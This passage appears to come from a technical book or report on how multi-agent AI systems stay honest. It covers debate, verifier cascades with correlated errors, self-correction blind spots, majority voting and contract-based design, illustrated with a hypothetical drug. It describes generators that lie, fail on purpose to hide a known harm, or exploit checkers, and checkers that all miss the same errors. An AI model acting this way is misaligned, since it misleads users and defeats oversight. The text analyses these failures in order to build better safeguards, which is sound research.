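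Debate would probably have caught the error in the tarvolin answer. A model assigned to argue against the drug, with access to all three documents, would have quoted the sentence about healthy kidneys from the pharmacology paper and the heart-rhythm result from the safety report. The judge would have needed to read those two passages and understand why slow clearance matters.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a limited judge settle the same large class of questions as Shamir's result. Perfect play is a strong assumption. The judge must also rule correctly on the last small point, and the debaters must be about equally capable and not cooperate to fool the judge. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates that exposed a weakness. A dishonest model made a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest opponent knew the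 conclusion was wrong but could not identify which step to attack.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it no longer has to find the exact flaw. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is not yet known whether real disputes meet that condition.

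The experiments are encouraging on tasks where the debaters have information the judge lacks. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read, after hearing two models that had read it argue for different answers. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a simple program checked whether each quotation was genuine, so part of the judges' evidence came from a checker with a false-accept rate near zero. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate helped most on this kind of task and had mixed results on others. Both teams used models that are now far behind the best ones, so the figures may no longer hold. A developer has to measure a debate's false-accept rate, and unlike the 0.0001 of the sum-check protocol,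 it may rise when the debaters become more persuasive.

### How a filter that passes only truths can mislead

Suppose a developer does have a perfect checker for medical claims, one with f = 0. The generator writes 20 true statements about tarvolin, ten about benefits and ten about harms. The checker accepts only statements that the evidence establishes beyond reasonable doubt, and the system shows the user every accepted statement.

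Benefits are usually easier to establish than harms. Most patients' blood pressure responds to a drug that works, so a trial with a few hundred people can show the effect. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The trial of 2,000 patients in the tarvolin example would have had an 18 percent chance. A single case is also weak evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway.

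Let the checker accept 90 percent of the true statements about benefits and 10 percent of the true statements about harms. On average, the user sees nine benefits and one harm. If b is the share of the true statements that concern benefits, and t_b and t_h are the two true-accept rates, the share of benefits in the answer is

b t_b / [b t_b + (1 − b) t_h]

When b = 0.5, t_b = 0.9 and t_h = 0.1, the result is 90 percent. The formula has the same form as the one for accepted answers, with harms in place of errors. A checker that is strict about one kind of claim filters out claims of that kind, whether or not they are false.

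The user isn't foolish to be misled. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that tarvolin has a particular serious side effect. The answer lists nine verified benefits and doesn't mention it. If she assumes that the checker would have confirmed a real side effect 90 percent of the time, as it does with benefits, she should lower her estimate to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

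In fact the checker confirms such harms only 10 percent of the time, so the correct probability is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28, barely below the 0.3 she started with. She wrongly believes she has nearly ruled out the side effect.

This resembles the selective search, in which the system read only four of 20 studies, but here the system may have read everything and made no errors. A more accurate checker wouldn't help, since this one already accepts no falsehoods. A stricter checker would make the answer worse if it removed the only harm left on the list.

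This happens in software as well as medicine. It is easier to verify that a program gives the right dose for 50 test patients than to verify that it never gives any patient a lethal one. Generally, one example can show that something exists or can work, but showing that it never goes wrong requires ruling out every exception. Warnings about rare failures tend to involve the second, harder kind of check.

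### Reporting what the checker could not settle

The obvious fix is for the system to report what it could not verify. The worried patient would have learned more from "We could not confirm or rule out harm to patients with kidney disease" than from any of the nine benefits. A checker therefore needs at least three verdicts: established, refuted and unsettled. Ghosh's messages between agents already carry labels of this kind, and the system would now show them to the user as well.

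A developer might object that a list of everything unverified would be endless and would undo the checker's work. If the generator is unreliable, most of its unverified claims may be false. To frighten people away from tarvolin, a generator could propose 500 imaginary side effects, and the system would print every one as "not ruled out".

The objection is right about lists that the generator writes, but it doesn't apply if someone else writes the questions. The developer could set them in advance for every drug: whether it works, what common side effects it has, and whether it is dangerous in pregnancy, with kidney or liver disease, or alongside other medicines. The system would then report on each question, and the generator couldn't add or remove any. The challenge file does this job in Lean. Similarly, medical journals ask researchers to register a trial's outcomes before it starts so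 that nobody can quietly drop the ones that turned out badly.

When a system calls a claim "unsettled", the evidence may be missing, or the generator may never have submitted it. A mathematician who asks an AI system to prove a conjecture and gets nothing back can't tell whether the conjecture is false, is too hard to prove, or was never attempted. Asking the generator to prove either the claim or its opposite helps a little, since either proof would settle the question. If it proves neither, the system should report how much effort it made, for example "no accepted proof either way in 200 attempts". A generator can still hide a harm by failing on purpose, but the user will at least see that the question is open.

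### Honest, or only accurate?

Suppose a generator wants people to take tarvolin. It submits 100 claims to a perfect checker, including 90 that the generator believes are false, and the user sees only the ten true ones. Some would call this system honest because it never tells the user anything false. Others would call it accurate but not honest, because its generator lies.

On the part-by-part standard, the system is dishonest, because the generator asserted 90 things that it took to be false, and lies count under that standard even when they fail. One can object that the generator didn't assert anything. A model told to propose candidates is only guessing, and an agent that submits a doubtful proof to Lean to see what happens hasn't lied to anyone. That objection holds for most generators in practice, but not for one that adds "I have checked this and it is correct" without having checked.

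The standard also gives a strange result in the other direction. If the generator is badly informed, it may try to deceive the user with a claim that happens to be true. The checker accepts the claim, and the user learns something true.

The system does better on the pooled-information standard, because ten true claims about benefits are consistent with all the information in the system. The generator's lies don't count against the answer, since a false message is not evidence about the drug. But the generator may know that tarvolin harms patients with kidney disease and never submit that claim, and its knowledge is arguably part of the system's information. A claim that tarvolin is suitable for these patients would conflict with that knowledge, and a perfect checker would stop it. The system still passes if the answer doesn't mention them, because leaving them out creates no conflict.

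The system then fails the audience standard. A user who asked whether the drug is safe and received ten verified benefits will believe something that information inside the system counts against. With the fixed list of questions, the same generator and checker could pass, because the user would see that nobody had settled the question about kidneys. On this standard, a dishonest component does no harm as long as it cannot choose what the user hears about. The Fermat proof passes easily because humans chose the question, and "Lean has checked a proof of this theorem" would mislead nobody even if half of the agents had been trying to sabotage the work.

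The case for calling such a system honest is that people already judge institutions by their final output. If a reporter invents stories but the newspaper's fact-checkers stop every one, readers have no complaint about the newspaper. We can also say that the system takes to be true whatever its checker has accepted. It asserts nothing else, so it fits the definition of honesty by Friedl and colleagues about as well as a single model does.

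However, the newspaper's editors presumably want to print the truth, and would dismiss the reporter if they found out about the lying. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, honesty gives others a reason to trust an agent to cooperate, and the generator's lying gives them a reason not to. The user can rely only on the checker, as people rely on an alarm clock. This matters when she asks something the checker can't settle, such as which of two unproven treatments looks more promising. An honest generator can give its best guess and say that it is a guess, but the system has to withhold the lying generator's guess because it is worthless or even harmful.

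For questions that a sound checker covers, the dispute seems to be mostly about the word "honest". The user gets the same true statements whether or not they count as honest, and she can verify them without knowing anything about the generator's motives. The dispute becomes practical when a question is outside the checker's reach, or when the effort of checking matters. The Lean manual treats a tick mark in the editor as enough for everyday work, when the user trusts whoever wrote the code she builds on. For a proof that may be malicious, it calls for a trusted challenge file, a sandbox and several kernels. Few fields outside mathematics have tools comparable to these, and in fields without them a developer still has to care whether the generator is honest.

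## What extra checkers add when they miss the same errors

If a checker lets through too many wrong answers, a developer can add more checkers and require an answer to pass all of them. Each one should catch some errors the others missed, but how many depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) shows how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, each component of a circuit has a constant probability of failure. The remedy is to do everything several times and take the majority result, so that a minority of faulty copies doesn't change the outcome.

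Suppose three copies of a part each give a wrong signal 1 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 times. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so the circuit has to keep correcting errors all the way through and not only at the end. If the parts are good enough to begin with, adding copies can bring the probability of an overall error as close to zero as the designer likes, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, explain.

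The calculation multiplies 0.01 by itself, which is correct only if the copies fail independently. If every failure comes from a power cut that hits all three copies at once, the majority is wrong 1 percent of the time, and adding more copies would not help.

### Independent checks in sequence

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a modern version of this result for checkers. If k checkers have the same true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f, and make independent errors, an answer that passes them all has

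odds of being correct = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)ᵏ

where p is again the generator's success rate. Take the hospital's weaker generator, whose repairs to the dosing program work 5 percent of the time, and checkers that accept 90 percent of working repairs and 10 percent of faulty ones:

| Checks passed | Odds that the repair works | Share of accepted repairs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
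| 1 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 97.5% |

With one checker, that share stayed at 32 percent when the generator made more attempts. Adding checks to each attempt raises it quickly, but three checks also reject 27 percent of the working repairs, and the generator needs about 27 attempts on average before one passes all three.

Checking can also take far fewer model calls than voting. In one of Aksu's examples, a generator is right 55 percent of the time, and each checker accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Five checks bring reliability to 99.9 percent with a few dozen calls, while a majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400.

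Checkers are independent in the sense used here if, when one accepts a particular wrong answer, the next is no more likely to accept that answer than any other wrong answer. Good checkers can be independent in this sense and still agree often, because they all accept most correct answers.

### Why later checks face harder errors

Real errors differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose the generator has written 1,000 faulty repairs. The fault is obvious in 800 of them, and each check accepts only 10 percent of these. The other 200 give the right dose except to patients with failing kidneys, and each check accepts 90 percent of these. Each check's false-accept rate over all 1,000 is therefore 26 percent.

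| Checks passed | Obvious faults left | Subtle faults left | All faults left | Prediction from the 26% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 260 | 260 |
| 2 | 8 | 162 | 170 | 68 |
| 3 | 1 | 146 | 147 | 18 |

The first check removes 74 percent of the faulty repairs, the second removes 35 percent of those that reach it, and the third only 14 percent. The third checker is as good as the first, but nearly all the faulty repairs that reach it have the kind of fault that checkers like it miss.

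Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general formula. Let A be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, which varies from one wrong answer to another. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer passes k checks is the average of Aᵏ, called the k-th moment of A:

mₖ = E[Aᵏ]

If the checks never reject a correct answer, then

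P(correct | all k checks accept) = p / [p + (1 − p) mₖ]

When A is the same for every wrong answer, mₖ equals fᵏ, and the formula gives the same result as Aksu's. When A varies, the two formulas still match for the first check, but from the second check onward mₖ is larger than fᵏ, so reliability is lower than independence predicts. Even a developer who measures one checker accurately can therefore greatly overestimate the reliability of five by assuming independence.

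Han works out a case in which half of the generator's answers are correct and a check accepts 30 percent of wrong answers on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3, where 0 means the verdicts are independent and 1 means they always match.

| Number of checks | Reliability if errors were independent | Reliability with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
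| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 20 times what it would be if the checks missed errors independently, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured on a deployed system, and Han tested the method only on simulated data.

The fifth row of such a table is easy to check by hand. The first five checks have false-accept rates of 0.30, 0.51, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74. Their product is about 0.049, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3 percent. By the tenth check, the false-accept rate has risen to 0.86.

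A developer could estimate the correlation without running a long chain of checks. Han suggests collecting wrong answers from the generator itself and giving each one to the checker twice. In the example, 30 percent would pass once and about 15.3 percent would pass both times, compared with 9 percent if the verdicts were independent. The correlation is then

(0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

The wrong answers used to test a checker have to come from the generator it will check. A checker may easily catch mistakes that people invent for a test but miss the ones its generator tends to make.

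### The limit that a blind spot sets

In the table above, reliability still creeps towards 100 percent. It stops short if the checkers have a blind spot, a kind of error that they accept every time. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 500 correct ones and 500 wrong ones, and 10 percent of the wrong ones fall in the blind spot. Even if the checks eventually catch every other error and never reject a correct answer, 500 correct answers and 50 wrong ones will remain. The share that are correct is

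500 / 550 ≈ 91 percent

and no number of further checks can raise it. In terms of odds, one check or a thousand can multiply them by at most ten, which is one divided by the share of errors in the blind spot.

When the generator is weaker, the same blind spot leaves a larger share of errors among the accepted answers. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are correct, 95 of the 950 wrong ones will pass every check, and only about 34 percent of the accepted answers will be correct.

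Blind spots are also hard to detect. Han simulated two checkers that differed only in how they treated the worst 10 percent of errors. One always accepted them, and the other accepted them 97 percent of the time. With unlimited checks, the first leads to 91 percent reliability and the second to 100 percent. But an error that a checker accepts 97 percent of the time still passes five checks in a row 86 percent of the time, so five checks per answer barely distinguished the two, while 50 distinguished them clearly.

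### When another check makes the answer less reliable

So far we have assumed that checks never reject a correct answer. Real checks do, and adding more of them can then lower reliability. Suppose we have the same 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, with 50 of the wrong ones in the blind spot, and each check independently accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong answers outside the blind spot.

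| Checks | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 2 | 405 | 55 | 88% |
| 5 | 295 | 50 | 86% |
| 10 | 174 | 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 61 | 50 | 55% |

The first two checks remove nearly all the errors outside the blind spot. Each later check removes a tenth of the remaining correct answers and almost no wrong ones. In general, another check helps only if it is more likely to accept the remaining correct answers than the remaining wrong ones.

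Extra checks can reduce reliability even without a complete blind spot. In another of Han's calculated examples, a check accepts 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average, but both rates vary from answer to answer. Reliability rises from 69 percent after one check to 79 percent after five, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. The formula that assumes independent checks predicts almost 100 percent after twenty. Reliability falls because the wrong answers that nearly always pass outnumber the correct answers that do.

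The odds that an accepted answer is correct depend on t whether or not the generator can try again after a rejection. With twenty checks and retries, the hospital would wait much longer and still get a wrong answer 45 percent of the time. Han therefore seems mistaken when he suggests that, with retries, rejecting correct answers only causes delay.

### A model checking its own work

The easiest checker to add is the generator itself, or another copy of it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models notice an error in their own answer as readily as in someone else's. Each test placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the answer the model had supposedly begun to write, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer.

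The "self-correction blind spot" is the share of this ability that a model loses when the mistake appears to be its own:

1 − (success with its own mistake / success with the user's mistake)

A model that corrects 80 percent of mistakes when they are the user's and 28 percent when they are its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent, because its success rate falls by that proportion. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent over 14 openly available models that did not use extended reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced these models' blind spot by 89.3 percent. Models that used extended reasoning had a small blind spot or none.

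Han cites this figure as the share of a model's own errors that survive its checking, but Tsui had planted the errors. A smaller test used mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared to come from the user, the models corrected only between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. This result is worse for a developer who wants to use a second copy of a model as a checker, because the second copy avoids the tendency to leave one's own errors uncorrected but has no more knowledge than the first. The test may somewhat understate how well a second copy would check, since it counted an error as caught only if the model reached the right answer, and a checker only has to reject the wrong one.

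### Nine judges with about two votes

Many developers use models from different companies, hoping that these will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine leading models of the time from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said.

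If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes vary about as much as those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. The average correlation between two of the nine models was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 / r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would have only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

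A chain of checks passes an answer only if every checker accepts it, so the unanimous verdicts matter most here. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong about 9.1 percent of those. With independent judges, the error rate would have been about 0.02 percent. This matters for honesty as well as accuracy. A system that tells its user "nine AI models checked this and all agreed" may be telling the truth, but a user who takes them for nine separate opinions will trust the answer far too much. On the audience standard, the statement needs a warning that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

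Some of the disagreement with the human majority may be due to ambiguous sentences more than faulty judgment. Kohli repeated the test on a task where the models chose the better of two replies and the right choice was fixed in advance. The panel was right 92.7 percent of the time but still had only 1.99 effective votes. Both tasks involve choosing from a short list, and errors could overlap less when checkers review long reports or programs.

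### How good the individual checkers are

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use when training language models. In one study, a language model checking answers to a set of mathematics problems accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the correct ones. Its acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 2.5 (83.8 / 33.6). In a different test, another model-based checker accepted just 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Its acceptance multiplied the odds by about 30, so it was much stronger evidence that an answer was correct, even though this checker rejected a larger share of correct answers.

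Other findings in the review support the assumption that error rates vary between answers. One checker rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. It also rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak generator but 17 percent of those from a strong one. Its acceptance could therefore multiply the odds that an answer from the strong generator was correct by at most 1 / 0.83, or 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

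A generator can also learn to exploit a checker, and the checker's error rate may then be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

Correlated errors don't defeat every system of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and one wrong move spoils it.

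Their system, MAKER, made a new call to the model for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any reply that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.

If each vote is independently right with probability p, and the only competition is a single wrong answer, the first answer to get k votes ahead is right with probability

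1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]

When an answer wins by k votes, the odds that it is right are the odds for one vote raised to the power k, just as odds multiply across independent checks. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes in the full puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing without an error to about 99.9 percent, and in the actual run every move was right.

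Several features of the puzzle made the errors nearly independent. The prompt contained the strategy and everything else needed to determine the one right move, so the model only had to follow the strategy. Nearly all the moves were equally easy. Each call started fresh, so an earlier reasoning error could not influence the next vote. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times.

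With so few errors in each run, that test could easily have missed an occasional shared error. In the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that on other tasks, a single step with an unusually high error rate could cause failure.

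Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places on a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, with voting. The error rate was close to zero for most moves. But with 12 or more pieces on each side, the model o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time.

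Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If each vote has a 40 percent chance of being right, the formula gives the right move a 23 percent chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and less than 2 percent when a ten-vote lead is required. So a method that solved a puzzle with over a million moves can fail on one with 168.

Pushkin and Abbé got further by giving the model more context. When its votes on a move disagreed, they had it plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, then took votes from those plans. Planning ahead sometimes exposed a mistake that the model missed when it considered one move alone. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces on each side, compared with 11 when it worked strictly one move at a time.

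Most research questions lack the features that helped MAKER. In the tarvolin case, a thousand copies of the lead agent would have received the same three replies, and nearly all would probably have written the same reassuring sentence. Letting the models argue doesn't make their errors independent either. The theory in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER's design but excludes general debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

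### What makes checkers' errors less alike

Using another model family is the easiest change, though its benefit varies. In Kohli's main test, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (about 0.44) than between families (0.39). The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, even fewer than the full panel. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a second family could have helped a great deal. A developer therefore has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the task in question.

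Giving a checker different evidence can help where changing its model cannot. Aksu proves that any number of checkers reading the same evidence can do no better than the best possible judgment based on that evidence. The tarvolin system's checker received only the draft and the replies, so adding checkers from five other companies would not have helped. One checker that opened the pharmacology paper and the safety report could have caught the error.

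Executable tests provide a different kind of evidence. A model that reads a dosing program may be misled by plausible code, but running the program shows what dose it gives. However, tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one benchmark's original tests accepted 15.3 percent of programs that a larger test set rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong on inspection. If the generator writes its own tests, it may repeat its mistake in them. A model that left out kidney disease when writing the dosing program could easily leave it out again when choosing the test patients.

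An imperfect second checker can help a lot if it misses different errors. If half of the answers are correct and every copy of a checker always misses the same 10 percent of errors, adding copies can't raise reliability above 91 percent. Adding a different checker that also always misses 10 percent of errors would raise the limit to 99 percent if the two blind spots overlap only by chance, because only 1 percent of errors would be invisible to both.

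## What the parts must guarantee for the whole to be honest

Checkers catch errors that some component has already made. A developer can also ask in advance what each component would have to do for the final answer to be right. Engineers who assemble aircraft and robots from parts built by different teams do this with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning.

### Chaining guarantees

Each component gets a contract with two parts, an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it passes on. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent must issue refunds only within the authorized limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorization information. If that information is invalid, the agent hasn't broken its contract, whatever it pays out. Contracts form a chain when each component's guarantee meets the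 next one's assumption. For the question about tarvolin and kidney disease, a short chain might look like this:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The query names the drug | It returns every document in the library about tarvolin |
| Readers | Together they receive all those documents, along with the user's question | Their replies include every finding on how the body clears the drug and what high doses do |
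| Lead agent | The replies contain every such finding in the library | The answer follows from all the replies taken together |

If all three contracts hold, the lead agent receives both the finding that healthy kidneys clear the drug and the finding about heart rhythm, and its answer must take both into account. Anyone can check this by comparing each guarantee with the assumption below it, without examining the whole system.

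The original system broke this chain at the readers. The lead agent sent them a narrow question about reported harm instead of the user's question, so the readers' assumption was false and their correct replies of "no" did not violate their contract. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes the same fault in a warehouse robot whose vision component locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A team designing the steering might be told only to reach the dock without coming too close to anyone. Their steering could pass every test that assumed perfect vision, then turn the real robot too fast for the vision component to locate people accurately.

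Damera and colleagues calculate the missing component's contract from the others. Let A and G be the assumption and guarantee of the whole system, and A′ and G′ those of the other components. The weakest contract that still makes the system work is

if A and G′ hold, then G and A′ must hold

People who write requirements by hand tend to forget A′. In the tarvolin system, A′ includes the condition that every reader gets the user's question, so the lead agent's contract would have required the agent to send that question.

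Contracts can also depend on one another in a circle. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may rely on all the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, notes that such reasoning is valid only under certain technical conditions. Suppose the lead agent's contract guarantees that its statements are right whenever the checker's approvals are, and vice versa. If both are wrong, neither contract is broken, because the assumption behind each has failed. Something outside the circle has to support it, such as a component that opened the document.

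Language models meet any guarantee only some of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore chains contracts that hold with a stated probability. If each of three contracts holds 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones have held, all three hold with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. If a developer knows only that each contract holds 95 percent of the time overall, the worst case is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 for three contracts and zero for 20. None of these figures depends on the contracts failing independently.

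### Properties that depend on more than one run

Contracts suit rules of the form "this never happens", such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". A single run of the system, from question to answer, either breaks such a rule or doesn't. But Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, point out that for many security requirements, whether one run is acceptable depends on what other runs are possible.

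They give the example of a program that chooses freely between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. Whatever the secret is, the program might print either digit, so the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If a programmer then settles the choice so that the program always prints the secret bit, the new program reveals the secret, even though the old one could have produced any of its outputs.

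A system built by connecting components can also fail requirements like this, even if each component meets them. Daryl McCullough showed this in 1987, according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011). This is a problem for large projects, where separate teams hope to verify their own parts. McLean (1994) works through one of McCullough's examples in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, and a simplified version follows.

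Two machines each receive secret messages and eventually answer all of them. When a public "cancel" request arrives, a machine may display "nothing to cancel" only if it has answered every secret message so far. It may also display nothing. Either display is possible whether or not there were secret messages, so one machine's display never reveals whether it received any. If the machines are connected so that each one's secret answers become the other's secret messages, a single secret message starts an endless exchange, and one machine or the other always has a message left to answer. An observer who sees "nothing to cancel" on both displays can therefore be certain that no secret message came in.

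McLean calculates that someone inside could use this effect to leak about a sixth of a bit each time, even if neither machine leaked anything on its own. The loop causes the leak, because the same requirement still holds when machines are connected in a one-way line. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved in *How and why feedback composition fails* that a loop is the only kind of connection that can make the requirement fail.

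AI research systems contain many loops. For example, a lead agent writes new queries after reading the replies, and a checker sends drafts back for revision. The theorems give a developer reason to doubt that components tested without loops will behave the same way in one, but they concern secrecy and don't show that such loops make a system dishonest.

### Which kind of property honesty is

The part-by-part standard prohibits certain events, so an observer who knew what each component took to be true could check compliance one run at a time.

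Checking the pooled-information standard means comparing the system's answer with everything its components held. An observer with a full record of the run can make that comparison, but no component can make it from its own inputs alone. Even the full record may not be enough, because what a piece of evidence supports can depend on other runs. The weight of the four reports of liver damage, for example, depended on whether the search would have found reports of healthy livers just as readily.

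Whether a system meets the audience standard almost always depends on what it does in other runs. A patient who reads an answer without a warning is reassured because she assumes the system would have warned her of a danger. If it never warns anyone, the same answer misleads her, and no one could tell this from the record of her one conversation. A developer can also break the standard in the same way that the programmer gave away the secret bit. Suppose a search tool lists equally relevant studies in random order, and someone changes it to put the manufacturer's studies first. The old tool could have returned any list that the new one returns, but users now get a slanted picture.

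The pooled-information and audience standards therefore require guarantees about what components pass on, including what they would have passed on if the evidence had been different.

### Five duties for components

The failures in the tarvolin examples suggest five duties:

- Every component passes on the findings, conditions and doubts that bear on the user's question, even if its own instructions were narrower.
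- Every claim keeps its provenance at each handoff.
- A component that searches reports what it looked for, how it ranked the results, what it opened and what it left unread.
- A component that combines claims reports how likely they are to be true together, as well as how likely each one is.
- When a check fails, the system abstains on that point and tells the user what remains open.

A component can be honest in the best-guess sense without fulfilling any of these duties. The lead agent is mostly responsible for reporting joint confidence, because no reader knows what the other readers will claim.

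An example from Rushby shows why provenance matters even when components agree. Aircraft often use pairs of identical processors that do the same calculation, and a comparison shuts the pair down if the results differ. An automated search for hidden assumptions found a case in which both processors work perfectly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result, so the comparison passes a wrong answer. To fix this, each processor sends its input with its output so the comparison can detect that the inputs differ. Two subagents that agree about tarvolin should likewise send the passages they relied on.

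### Why the duties would be enough

Suppose every component carries out these duties, and the answer still conflicts with the information held across the system. Then something relevant never reached the lead agent, or the agent gave it the wrong weight, or the agent drew the wrong conclusion. Each duty rules out one such fault, but only on a further assumption:

| Possible fault | Duty that rules it out | Assumption |
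|---|---|---|
| A relevant finding or doubt gets lost on the way | Pass on what bears on the question | Each component can recognize relevance from its own part of the evidence |
| The lead agent counts one source twice, or mistakes a report for an observation | Keep provenance | The records are correct and reveal every shared source of error |
| The lead agent takes a slanted sample to be typical | Report the search | The search component can tell how its selection is slanted |
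| The lead agent misjudges several claims taken together | Report joint confidence | The lead agent reasons correctly from what it has |
| One of these faults happens anyway | Abstain when a check fails | The check detects the fault |

The argument for the top row follows the information from one handoff to the next. If a component receives everything relevant and passes it all on, the next component receives everything relevant too, and so on up to the lead agent. With the right weights and sound reasoning, the lead agent then reaches an answer that agrees with the pooled information. If something goes wrong and a check detects it, the system answers "I don't know", which doesn't contradict any information it holds.

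The assumption about reasoning arguably contains most of the conclusion, since an agent that has all the evidence and judges it perfectly will meet the pooled-information standard almost by definition. The duties are still useful because they get the evidence to the agent, and a developer can test most of them at a single handoff.

The assumptions are mainly about competence, and today's systems don't fully satisfy them. Even when given all the records, GPT-5.4 got nine of the 100 *DRNOISE* questions wrong when a false summary was present. Correcting for search bias requires a log of how likely the search was to open each document, and few search tools keep one.

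The assumption about checks is doubtful when the checker is another copy of the model it checks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both were copies of Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. At that rate of overlap, two copies that each failed 5 percent of the time would both fail about 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if their failures were independent. This overlap does no harm when both agents have to succeed anyway, but it undermines any plan that relies on one agent to catch the other's failures. Using a different model for one agent made their failures less correlated, but choosing that model from a different company made no further detectable difference.

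### An answer that fulfils every duty and still misleads

Suppose one trial gave tarvolin to 100 patients with kidney disease and a placebo to another 100. Three patients on the drug and one on the placebo went on to kidney failure. The assistant writes:

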